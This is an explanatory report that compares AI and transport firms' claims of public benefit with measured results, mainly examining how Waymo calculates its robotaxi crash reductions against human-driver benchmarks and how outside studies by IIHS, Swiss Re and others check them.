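# AI firms' claims of public benefit compared with results after deployment

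## What do firms promise, and how can a promise be tested?

Companies that build autonomous systems, meaning machines and software that act without a person directing each step, often say that their products improve life for everybody. Robotaxi operators speak of safer roads, and AI laboratories speak of benefits for all of humanity. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft, whose passengers book a trip by app with a human driver, spoke of less traffic. Each of these is a benefit claim, a firm's public statement that its product helps people in general and not only its customers. Uber and Lyft also treated ride-hailing as a stage toward self-driving fleets, and they have a long record, with Uber operating in New York since 2011.

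Firms' claims vary widely in what they commit the firm to. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes crash data through June 2026 under the statement that its driving system is "already making roads safer" where it operates. In July 2015, Uber announced a goal to "take 1 million cars off the road in New York City" with uberPOOL, a service that put passengers with similar routes into one car. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, opened its public policy agenda with its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity".

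### Purpose, forecast and measured effect

OpenAI's sentence states a purpose. The company's Charter, a short document of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it does not define "benefits". The mission includes no quantity, date or comparison, so no data could contradict it. OpenAI also says it will consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others reach the same outcome, so a rival's success could count as its own. Outsiders can still ask whether OpenAI's conduct fits that purpose. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) traces changes in the mission's wording through the company's tax filings.

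Uber worded its claim as a goal ("our goal is simple"), but it is also a forecast, because it describes what the product will do and anyone can later check whether it did. The forecast was for a million cars, roughly a third of the more than 2.7 million vehicles that Uber counted entering the city each day. It has no deadline, though, so it can never quite be proved wrong. Fortune (2016) reported a more testable forecast from Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer, who predicted that private car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities by 2025. That date has passed, so a count of household cars would show whether he was right. Uber (2015) made a much less testable claim in a launch post of February 18, which told Los Angeles that uberPOOL "can" halve the number of cars on its roads. Almost nothing that happened afterward could refute that claim, because "can" means only that the result is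 possible.

Waymo's sentence describes a measured effect, something the product has already done. It is the easiest of the three to check because the events are in the past and left records. Some claims only look like measured effects. TED, the conference organization, wrote in its summary of a talk by Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick that uberPOOL "took 7.9 million miles off the roads" of Los Angeles in its first eight months. The claim is precise and in the past tense, but miles that weren't driven can't be observed, so the figure depends on an assumption about what the passengers would have done otherwise.

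That assumption decides the result. Suppose two strangers share a five-mile ride. If each would have driven alone, sharing saves five miles. If one of them would have taken the bus, it saves nothing, and if both would have, it adds five. The bus is a realistic alternative: Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, cite surveys in which 43% to 61% of ride-hailing trips replaced transit, walking or cycling, or would not have happened at all. ("Transportation network company" is the legal term in California for a ride-hailing firm.)

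### Who hears the claims

Firms make benefit claims partly because several audiences, including regulators, reward them. In the summer of 2015, CBS News reported that the New York City Council was weighing bills to limit new for-hire vehicles and to study their effect on traffic. That July, Uber published its million-car goal in *Taking 1 Million Cars Off the Road in New York City* (2015), which closes by recommending technology over "regressive policies". On July 22 the city and Uber reached an agreement that included a traffic study, due at the end of November, according to *Statement from First Deputy Mayor Anthony Shorris* (2015).

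Customers read the same posts. The New York one advertised a $10 flat fare in Manhattan, and the Los Angeles one put the forecast of half as many cars next to a $1.65 booking fee. Recruits are a third audience, and OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* places the mission above an invitation to work there. Investors hear such claims too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied to sell shares to the public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The cover gives the company's public benefit purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

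A claim can serve all these purposes and still be true. But the firm benefits as soon as it makes the claim, while the evidence comes years later, if anyone gathers it. That is a reason to decide early how the claim will be tested.

### Beneficence

Research ethics calls the duty to do good "beneficence" and defines it in fairly demanding terms. The standard American source is the Belmont Report of April 18, 1979, which a national commission wrote after Congress in 1974 ordered a set of ethical principles for research on human subjects. The report notes that people often use "beneficence" for acts of kindness that go beyond strict obligation, but it treats beneficence as an obligation with two rules: do not harm, and "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms".

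Good intentions do not satisfy those rules because, as the commission explained, people have to learn what is harmful in order to avoid it. The duty to do good therefore includes a duty to find out. The commission wanted doctors to put radically new procedures through formal research early, to determine whether they were safe and effective. It also wanted a review committee to judge whether an investigator's estimates of harm and benefit were reasonable in light of known facts and other studies, so that the investigator would not be the only one assessing them.

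Two further points carry over to companies. First, a fair assessment has to weigh benefits and harms together. Anthropic put humanity's benefit on the cover of its filing and, in the same filing, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Second, who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens is a question of justice, as the commission held for research. For example, a robotaxi shares the road with cyclists who, unlike its passengers, did not choose to be involved.

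The analogy is limited because the commission wrote the Belmont Report for biomedical and behavioral research. In a footnote, it declined to set policy for social experimentation, which more closely describes putting driverless cars on city streets. The report does not bind Waymo or OpenAI, but a firm's critics and its own staff can both use its detailed account of what a serious promise of benefit requires.

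### The four steps

To test a forecast or a measured effect, an evaluator must name the outcome, choose a comparison and a denominator, and find out who holds the data.

It can be hard to name the outcome a firm has promised, because one claim can refer to several similar outcomes. At a meeting in China in June 2016, Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, explained his reasoning about traffic. According to the World Economic Forum's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick* (2016), he described 30 people whose 30 cars sit parked 96% of the day, and then "one car serving 30 people instead of 30 cars". This argument holds for parking but not for traffic, since 30 people making 30 separate trips create 30 trips' worth of driving whether they use one car or 30. Only shared rides change that. "Fewer cars" may mean fewer cars owned, fewer vehicle miles traveled (the total distance that all vehicles drive)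 or fewer vehicle hours of delay (the time lost compared with driving on an empty road, summed over all vehicles). A firm could reduce the first without reducing the other two.

OpenAI's mission does not name a specific outcome. A reader could choose one, such as longer lives or higher wages, but would then be testing their own claim rather than the company's.

Comparisons usually use rates. A rate is the number of events divided by the amount of activity, so a fleet with 10 crashes in 5 million miles has a rate of 2 crashes per million miles. If the same fleet has 15 crashes in 15 million miles the next year, its rate has fallen to 1 even though it had more crashes. Counts tend to rise as a company grows, which is why Waymo asks readers to look at rates.

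A benchmark is the rate for human drivers, or for ordinary practice, against which one judges the system. This rate varies widely by place. Waymo's benchmark for crashes with any reported injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a robotaxi with a rate of 3 would do better than human drivers in San Francisco but worse than those in Phoenix. A company that compared its Phoenix cars with San Francisco drivers could make them look much safer than human drivers even if they were no safer than drivers in Phoenix.

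A counterfactual is what would have happened without the product. Erhardt and colleagues estimated one for ride-hailing in San Francisco, where weekday vehicle hours of delay rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016. They estimated that delay would have risen by 22% without ride-hailing, which leaves 40 percentage points for ride-hailing to explain. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole increase to ride-hailing, although the number of jobs in the city also grew from 545,000 to 703,000. To separate the two effects, the researchers took the city's travel model, which reflected conditions in 2010, when ride-hailing was negligible, and ran it with the population, jobs and street layout of 2016. If that model understates the traffic that new jobs create, the estimate attributes too much of the delay to ride-hailing.

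People easily confuse a benchmark with a counterfactual, and the difference matters for Waymo's claim about safer roads. Waymo's benchmark is human drivers covering the same distance. The counterfactual is what would have happened without Waymo. If a passenger would otherwise have taken the subway, there would have been no car trip to compare with.

Any rate based on a limited number of events also depends partly on chance. A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data at a stated level of confidence, usually 95%. A fleet with 10 crashes in 10 million miles has a rate of 1 per million miles, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8. With 100 crashes in 100 million miles, the rate is the same but the interval is about 0.8 to 1.2. If the human benchmark is 1.5, the data are enough to conclude that the larger fleet is safer than human drivers, but not that the smaller one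 is. The interval accounts only for chance, so more miles narrow it but don't correct a wrong benchmark.

A safety claim also depends on its denominator, the amount of activity that crashes are divided by. Crashes per mile suit a comparison between drivers. Passengers care more about crashes per trip, which also depend on how far cars drive empty. Erhardt and colleagues cite estimates that ride-hailing cars drove empty for about 20% of their miles in San Francisco and about 50% in New York. At those rates, a four-mile ride involves an average of five miles of driving in San Francisco and eight in New York, and exposure to crashes rises in proportion. For the public as a whole, the natural measure is crashes per resident. Suppose a town's residents drive 10 million miles a year and have 4 crashes per million miles, or 40 in all. If robotaxis cut the rate to 2 but cheaper, easier rides double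 travel to 20 million miles, the town still has 40 crashes a year, so the number per resident hasn't fallen even though the rate per mile has halved.

A denominator also shows whether a total is large. Uber said Los Angeles had more than 5 million cars on the road. The 7.9 million miles that uberPOOL supposedly saved in eight months come to about a mile and a half for each of those cars.

The last step is to ask who holds the data, which often determines whether the other three steps are possible. Erhardt and colleagues had no trip records from Uber and Lyft, so they used data scraped over six weeks in the fall of 2016 from the companies' programming interfaces, the channels through which the apps fetch information. The data gave the positions of cars without passengers every five seconds. When a car vanished from the feed and reappeared elsewhere, the researchers inferred a trip between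 the two points. They could not tell from this how many rides were shared, and Uber's forecast depended on that number.

Robotaxi crashes are easier to study. A 2021 federal order, the Standing General Order, requires operators of vehicles with driving automation to report crashes to the US road safety regulator, which publishes the reports. Waymo takes its crash counts from these reports and uses its own mileage data to calculate a crash rate. It describes its sharing of safety data as voluntary. Without the mileage, outsiders would still have a list of crashes but would find it much harder to calculate a rate.

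## How does Waymo compare its crashes with those of human drivers, and what does it find?

Waymo publishes its comparison on its Safety Impact Hub web page, which it updates as federal crash reports come out. The newest release as of late November 2026 covers 271.3 million rider-only miles, Waymo's term for miles driven with no human driver in the car. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

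Waymo's own researchers developed the method. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) applied an early version to 7.1 million miles. They found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than the human benchmarks, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an outside paper on automated driving systems (ADS). In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Traffic Injury Prevention* peer-reviewed and published both papers. Waymo has since applied essentially the same method to almost five times as many miles, but the journal's reviewers did not assess those figures.

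### Which of Waymo's crashes count

Waymo reports its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under the Standing General Order, which covers crashes too minor for most human drivers to call the police. Until June 2025, operators had to report any crash that caused property damage. In 41% of the reported crashes in which a Waymo car collided with another vehicle or crashed alone, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour, which usually means a dent or a scratch.

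Comparing this raw total with police records would make almost any robotaxi fleet look dangerous. Waymo therefore focuses on outcomes that both sources record: an injury to anyone in the crash, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and a serious injury or death. It counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Since an amendment took effect on June 16, 2025, operators have had to report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000 or if the robotaxi crashed alone or struck something. Waymo (2025) explained in its release notes that no human data follow the same rule, so it stopped publishing its comparison for crashes of all severities combined, which it already considered its least trustworthy. The change should not affect the injury and airbag figures, because operators must still report all of those crashes.

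Waymo's injury category includes any crash in which someone alleges an injury, however minor. Since October 2024 Waymo has also reviewed case materials for injuries of unknown severity, which adds to its own count.

The serious-injury category has a stricter rule for counting crashes. Waymo requests the police report only when its federal filing lists the worst injury as serious or fatal, and it counts the crash only if the police report also records an incapacitating or fatal injury. A human driver's crash is included in the benchmark based on the police officer's judgment alone. If Waymo can't get the police report before publication, it marks the case "unknown". Both rules can only lower Waymo's count, and because the count is small, a few missing cases would matter.

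Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and crashes in which its car was legally parked, because police records don't include such vehicles as part of a crash either. The rule treats both sides alike, but if a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash does not count against Waymo. The comparison would miss a real harm if robotaxis caused such crashes more often than human drivers do.

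Outsiders can check these choices crash by crash, because Waymo publishes a file that lists each crash's federal report number and the categories Waymo placed it in. Waymo also publishes files of its mileage and benchmarks.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To calculate the crash rate for human drivers, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of vehicle miles traveled, both maintained by the states. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles in the counties where the robotaxis operate, on the types of road the comparison covers, which don't include freeways. They then divide the number of crashed vehicles by the miles traveled.

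The comparison counts crashed vehicles because a count of crashes would not be comparable with Waymo's rate. Waymo counts its own cars and their miles, and it doesn't know the mileage of the cars they collide with. In 2022, police in the United States recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, so there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

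If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done as well as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. At national rates, a robotaxi fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look more than 70% worse if its vehicle-level rate of 3.3 were compared with the crash-level rate of 1.9.

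Waymo's researchers then adjust for where the cars drive, because robotaxis go where their customers are, and dense parts of a city generally have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. They divide each area into small map cells and weight the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

Suppose human drivers in a county do 20% of their driving downtown, where they have 8 injury crashes per million miles, and 80% in the suburbs, where they have 2. Their average rate is 3.2. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, reweighting the human rates to match gives a benchmark of 6.2. A fleet with a rate of 3 would be 6% below the county average but 52% below the reweighted benchmark. The reweighted comparison is fairer because it accounts for the fleet driving more where crashes are more common, but much of a reported reduction can depend on this step. Waymo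 publishes the crash counts and mileage for each geographic cell, so other researchers can redo the calculation.

The last adjustment accounts for human drivers' crashes that never reach police records. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and the share is much higher for crashes with only property damage. If police record 68% of injury crashes, the true number is the recorded number divided by 0.68, or about 1.47 times as large. Waymo applies this correction only to its benchmark for injury crashes. It has no estimate of underreporting for airbag crashes, and it also leaves the benchmark for serious injuries uncorrected. Some crashes in those two categories probably go unreported as well, which would make Waymo's advantage there somewhat larger than its figures suggest.

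The 32% is a national estimate that NHTSA drew from several sources, including insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ by city and that it can't easily calculate a confidence interval for the estimate.

### The results through June 2026

Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77. Multiplying the difference by the mileage gives the number of crashes that Waymo says it avoided:

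(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 ≈ 841

The benchmark implies about 1,023 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars had about 183. The figure of 841 fewer crashes is an estimate, like uberPOOL's figure for miles saved in Los Angeles, but Waymo publishes its assumptions, so a reader can change one and see how the estimate changes.

Without the correction for underreporting, the injury benchmark falls to about 2.56. The reduction falls only from 82% to about 74%, but the number of crashes avoided falls by almost 40%, from 841 to about 513. For Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers, the true human rate would have to be 0.67, less than a fifth of the benchmark. No plausible error in the underreporting estimate is that large. The airbag figures, which include no correction, also show an 82% reduction, from 1.61 crashes per million miles to 0.29.

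Waymo's cars had 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, one in Phoenix and two in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark. This result made headlines, as in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

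Waymo calculates the confidence interval for its three crashes with the exact Poisson method, which assumes that crashes happen independently at a steady average rate. The method finds the range of averages that could reasonably have produced the observed count. There would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more crashes if the true average over this distance were 0.6, and a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer if it were 8.8. These two averages are the ends of the 95% interval, which is 85% to 99% below the 58 crashes that the benchmark implies.

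The 95% figure is therefore less exact than it looks, but even the low end of the range is a large improvement. If Waymo's entry rule had missed three serious crashes, counting them would lower the reduction to about 90%. For all injury crashes, which are much more numerous, the same method gives an interval of about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, still far below the benchmark.

Almost all the uncertainty in the result comes from the number of Waymo's own crashes, and the billions of miles of human driving do little to reduce it. Waymo illustrated this with an earlier set of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a reduction of 71%. It recalculated the interval for that reduction with different amounts of human driving. The interval barely changed beyond 100 million human miles, and the result would have been statistically significant with only 10 million.

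Waymo reported similar results in earlier releases. For the 170 million miles driven through December 2025, it reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer serious ones. In a June 24 post, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 82% and 94% for more than 220 million miles through March. This consistency is weaker evidence than it appears, because each release includes all the miles from the previous one.

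A better test is to subtract one release from the next. The March figures imply about 155 injury crashes where the benchmark predicted about 862. Subtracting these from the June totals leaves about 28 crashes in the newest 50 million miles or so, where the benchmark predicts about 160, again a reduction of a little over 80%. The result is approximate because Waymo rounds its percentages, and it holds only if the company did not revise the older data between releases. Still, it suggests that the cars, which were driving more than 4 million miles a week, did about as well in the spring of 2026 as before.

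### Differences between cities

The reduction varies a good deal by city. The table gives Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles. The last two columns, calculated from those figures, show the reduction without the underreporting correction and the number of crashes avoided when the correction is applied.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction without correction | Crashes avoided |
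|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% | 128 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% | 498 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% | 109 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% | 58 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% | 49 |

Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little between cities, while the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. The apparent size of the reduction therefore depends mostly on the benchmark. Waymo's cars crash slightly more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet the reduction there is 90% rather than 71%.

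San Francisco also accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the crashes avoided, so an error in its benchmark would affect the total more than an error in any other city's. If the true human crash rate there were half of what Waymo calculates, the city's reduction would still be 80%, but its number of crashes avoided would fall from 498 to about 221.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in Los Angeles. Without the underreporting correction, its cars had about half as many injury crashes per mile there as human drivers. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that the number of Waymo crashes in the city had tripled as the fleet grew, but that the rate per mile had fallen and most of the crashes were minor.

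The city figures for serious injuries need more caution. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, which Waymo's chart shows as a 100% reduction in each city. The benchmark predicts about ten in Los Angeles, so zero is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes there. It predicts only about 1.9 in Atlanta, where a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. That chance was about 30% for the June post, which covered only 5.4 million miles in Atlanta and compared Waymo's zero with the 1.2 serious crashes predicted for human drivers. Atlanta's results for injuries and airbags are statistically significant, so they are better evidence.

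### Differences between types of crash

Waymo also sorts the crashes by type. The next table compares the number of injury crashes the benchmark predicts over the full distance with the number Waymo's cars had.

| Type of crash | Benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
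| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% |

The table covers nine of the eleven types. By subtraction, the other two, head-on and backing crashes, account for about 16 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes.

Intersections account for the most avoided crashes, 389, or almost half of the total. Many intersection crashes happen because a driver runs a red light or misjudges a gap. A car that always watches in every direction can avoid making these mistakes and can avoid some of the crashes that other people's mistakes would cause. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes in its June post, called the intersection results "particularly positive" because intersections remain a serious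 safety problem.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* supports this pattern without needing mileage data. It examines only each crash type's share of all crashes. If the rate for one type falls by a larger percentage than the overall crash rate, that type's share also falls. The results agree in direction with the reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Kusano and colleagues (2025) found.

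Rear-end collisions make up almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars had, compared with about 17% of those the benchmark predicts. Their share is larger because the rates of other crashes are much further below the benchmark. The rate of rear-end injury crashes is still 48% below it, but the difference would be only about 23% without the correction for underreporting.

One likely reason is that a careful driver can do little about a car coming from behind. The airbag data fit this explanation. An airbag opened in at least one vehicle in about 79 crashes, but an airbag opened in the Waymo car in only about 13 of them. Frontal airbags mostly protect people in the car that hits another, so this is the pattern one would expect if other drivers often hit Waymo cars from behind.

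Robotaxis might still contribute to some of these collisions by braking or stopping in ways that human drivers don't expect. Waymo points out that its totals include every crash in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi stopped in the road, so the overall reduction already accounts for such crashes, whatever their cause. But Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, which it regards as a legal matter, and the rear-end figures don't show which car struck the other.

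### Limits of the comparison

Waymo admits several limits, including that it does not adjust for time of day, although its own researchers found that crash rates are generally higher late at night. The states publish human mileage only as an annual average, so Waymo cannot calculate a separate late-night benchmark from those data. If the robotaxis do a larger share of their driving late at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates their safety. If they do a smaller share, the comparison overstates it.

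The benchmark also includes every human driver in the area, including those who are drunk, looking at their phones, or driving old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo defends this choice by saying that it measures the effect of its cars on the status quo, which is a sensible comparison for a claim about "making roads safer". It is less useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber, who wants to know how robotaxis compare with sober people who drive for a living. Waymo says there are no public data on crashes and mileage for taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

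In its research on collision avoidance, Waymo compares its system with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The age of the human-driven cars probably matters less. When the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for newer human-driven cars alone, the gap narrowed only slightly.

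Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, while a robotaxi on its way to a pickup or a charging depot has nobody inside. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

Some of the reduction in injuries must therefore come from empty seats rather than better driving. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Since airbag crashes also fell by 82%, empty seats can't explain most of the improvement. This is a good argument for crashes overall, but it is weaker for serious injuries, because Waymo has recorded too few of them to separate the effect of empty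 seats from that of better driving.

The comparison covers surface streets only. Waymo has begun to accumulate freeway miles, but it says there are still too few for a statistical comparison, and it plans to report the two kinds of road separately once there are enough. The human benchmark excludes freeways, which generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a fair comparison has to exclude them from Waymo's mileage too. The hub describes the 271.3 million miles as driven without a human driver but doesn't mention the type of road. Any freeway miles in that total would lower Waymo's crash rate without changing the benchmark, and the bias would grow as the company expanded its freeway service.

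## Do outside researchers agree, and which firms can they check?

The most thorough outside check of Waymo's record supports the company's main claim. In July 2026, three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, estimated that Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They could not make the same estimate for Zoox, or for Cruise, the robotaxi firm that General Motors closed in December 2024, because neither had published usable mileage. Tesla's robotaxis, which started service after the study period, present a similar problem.

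### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 reports that operators had filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates, such as General Motors' and Cruise's separate reports on the same Cruise crashes, left 977 incidents. The researchers then removed 239 in which the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or the event, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car, did not count as a crash by their definition. They also removed two whose reports contained too little text to judge, which left 736.

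Most of the 736 crashes were too minor to compare with police records. Waymo handles this problem partly by raising the human crash rate to allow for crashes that drivers never report. The IIHS researchers instead removed robotaxi crashes that people would not normally report, and did not adjust the police figures. They read each operator's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They accepted a judgment if two of the three agreed, and discussed the other cases until they reached agreement.

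The researchers counted both the 80 incidents they marked "yes" and the 79 they marked "maybe", which together make up 22% of the total. Waymo had 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with no human driver in the car. Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%.

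The authors acknowledge that these judgments are subjective, and the result depends on them. If they had counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents, its rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But they counted 64, and would have had to count about 203 for Waymo's rate to match that of human drivers.

The researchers also checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, and concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But their figures suggest it was slightly too low. Because the remaining cases were so numerous, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and the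 reduction would be 59% rather than 68%, which is still large.

The study's judgments and human benchmark are independent of Waymo, but its mileage figures come from Waymo's 2025 paper. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind.

The crash accounts show who hit whom, which Waymo's data do not. The IIHS researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another car hit the Waymo 13 times, and the Waymo hit the car ahead twice. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Some other types of crash have too little data for a reliable comparison. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to more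 than three times above it.

### Differences between cities

The next table gives the IIHS results by city, in crashes per million miles. The last column, calculated from the study's rates, covers only crashes in which someone was hurt.

| Area | Million Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Injury crashes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% |
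| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | no Waymo injuries |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −81% |

The Austin result provides almost no evidence about safety, because two crashes are consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, compared with 35% in the IIHS data. One reason for the gap is that the two figures measure different outcomes. Waymo's figure covers injury crashes, for which the IIHS data show a 76% reduction. The 35% includes minor crashes, and Bay Area police seem to record few of those. Someone was hurt in 53% of the human crashes in the Bay Area data, compared with 29% in Phoenix, where the law also sets a lower damage threshold for reporting. IIHS judged Waymo's crashes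 by the same standard everywhere, so human drivers look better in places where police record fewer minor crashes.

The rest of the gap comes mainly from the benchmark. Waymo calculates that human drivers in the Bay Area have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS calculates 1.27. Without Waymo's correction for underreporting, its benchmark would still be about 4.56. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Waymo operated roughly within the city of San Francisco during the study period, while IIHS used data for the whole urban area, including Oakland. The IIHS benchmark therefore includes quieter roads than the ones Waymo's cars used and is probably too low for San Francisco.

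The human mileage data are also doubtful. Recorded driving in the Bay Area rose by 29% in 2024 while crashes fell slightly. The researchers suspect an error or a change in state reporting, but they found that such jumps did not substantially affect their overall conclusions.

### Insurance claims and types of crash

Insurance claims allow another comparison, which does not depend on anyone calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarizes a study by Swiss Re and Waymo of Waymo's liability claims. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, other people made nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. The benchmark for human drivers implies about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance, so Waymo's totals were 88% and 92% lower. Compared with newer human-driven cars alone, they were 86% and 90%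 lower. Because there were only two injury claims, the interval around the 92% reduction is wide, from about 71% to 99%.

The study and Waymo's crash comparison used different data but had much the same team. Luigi Di Lillo of Swiss Re was the lead author, and four of the six authors had also worked on Waymo's 2024 crash paper. Outsiders would also find the study hard to repeat because insurers rarely release claims data.

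*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types, so Jang could include every operator. A language model sorted the operators' written accounts into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times the other vehicle hit it. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was similar, but the uncertainty interval extended to almost one to two.

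These results can show that automated cars have a different mix of crash types, but not that they crash less often. A firm whose cars had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. The operators write the crash accounts, and their wording can mislead. In 26 crashes where contact data showed that the automated car was the one that struck, the language model's reading of the accounts matched only 7 times. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end comparison.

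### Objections to the comparisons

Zipper (2026) gathered the main objections in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, published in January, six months before the IIHS study. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, said he could not judge Waymo's safety because the company controls what it shares. He wanted raw data and controlled experiments. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data it publishes. The IIHS study has since answered part of Liu's objection. Its researchers read the federal reports themselves and built their own benchmark, but they still had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

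Liu also objected that Waymo's cars had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The IIHS figures exclude freeways but not other fast roads. About 37% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on roads with limits of 45 or higher, compared with 6% of Waymo's crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so the researchers could not adjust for this difference. Waymo's geographic weighting handles the problem better.

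Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimated the effect of empty cars. He reasoned that a robotaxi carries nobody half the time and one person the other half, while an ordinary taxi carries one person half the time and two the other half. By that estimate, robotaxis would have a third as many people inside who could be hurt.

In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Of their crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes, the number with a known or possible injury would rise from 21 to about 29, and the reduction in such crashes would fall from 75% to 66%. Empty seats therefore explain part of Waymo's advantage in injuries, but well under half.

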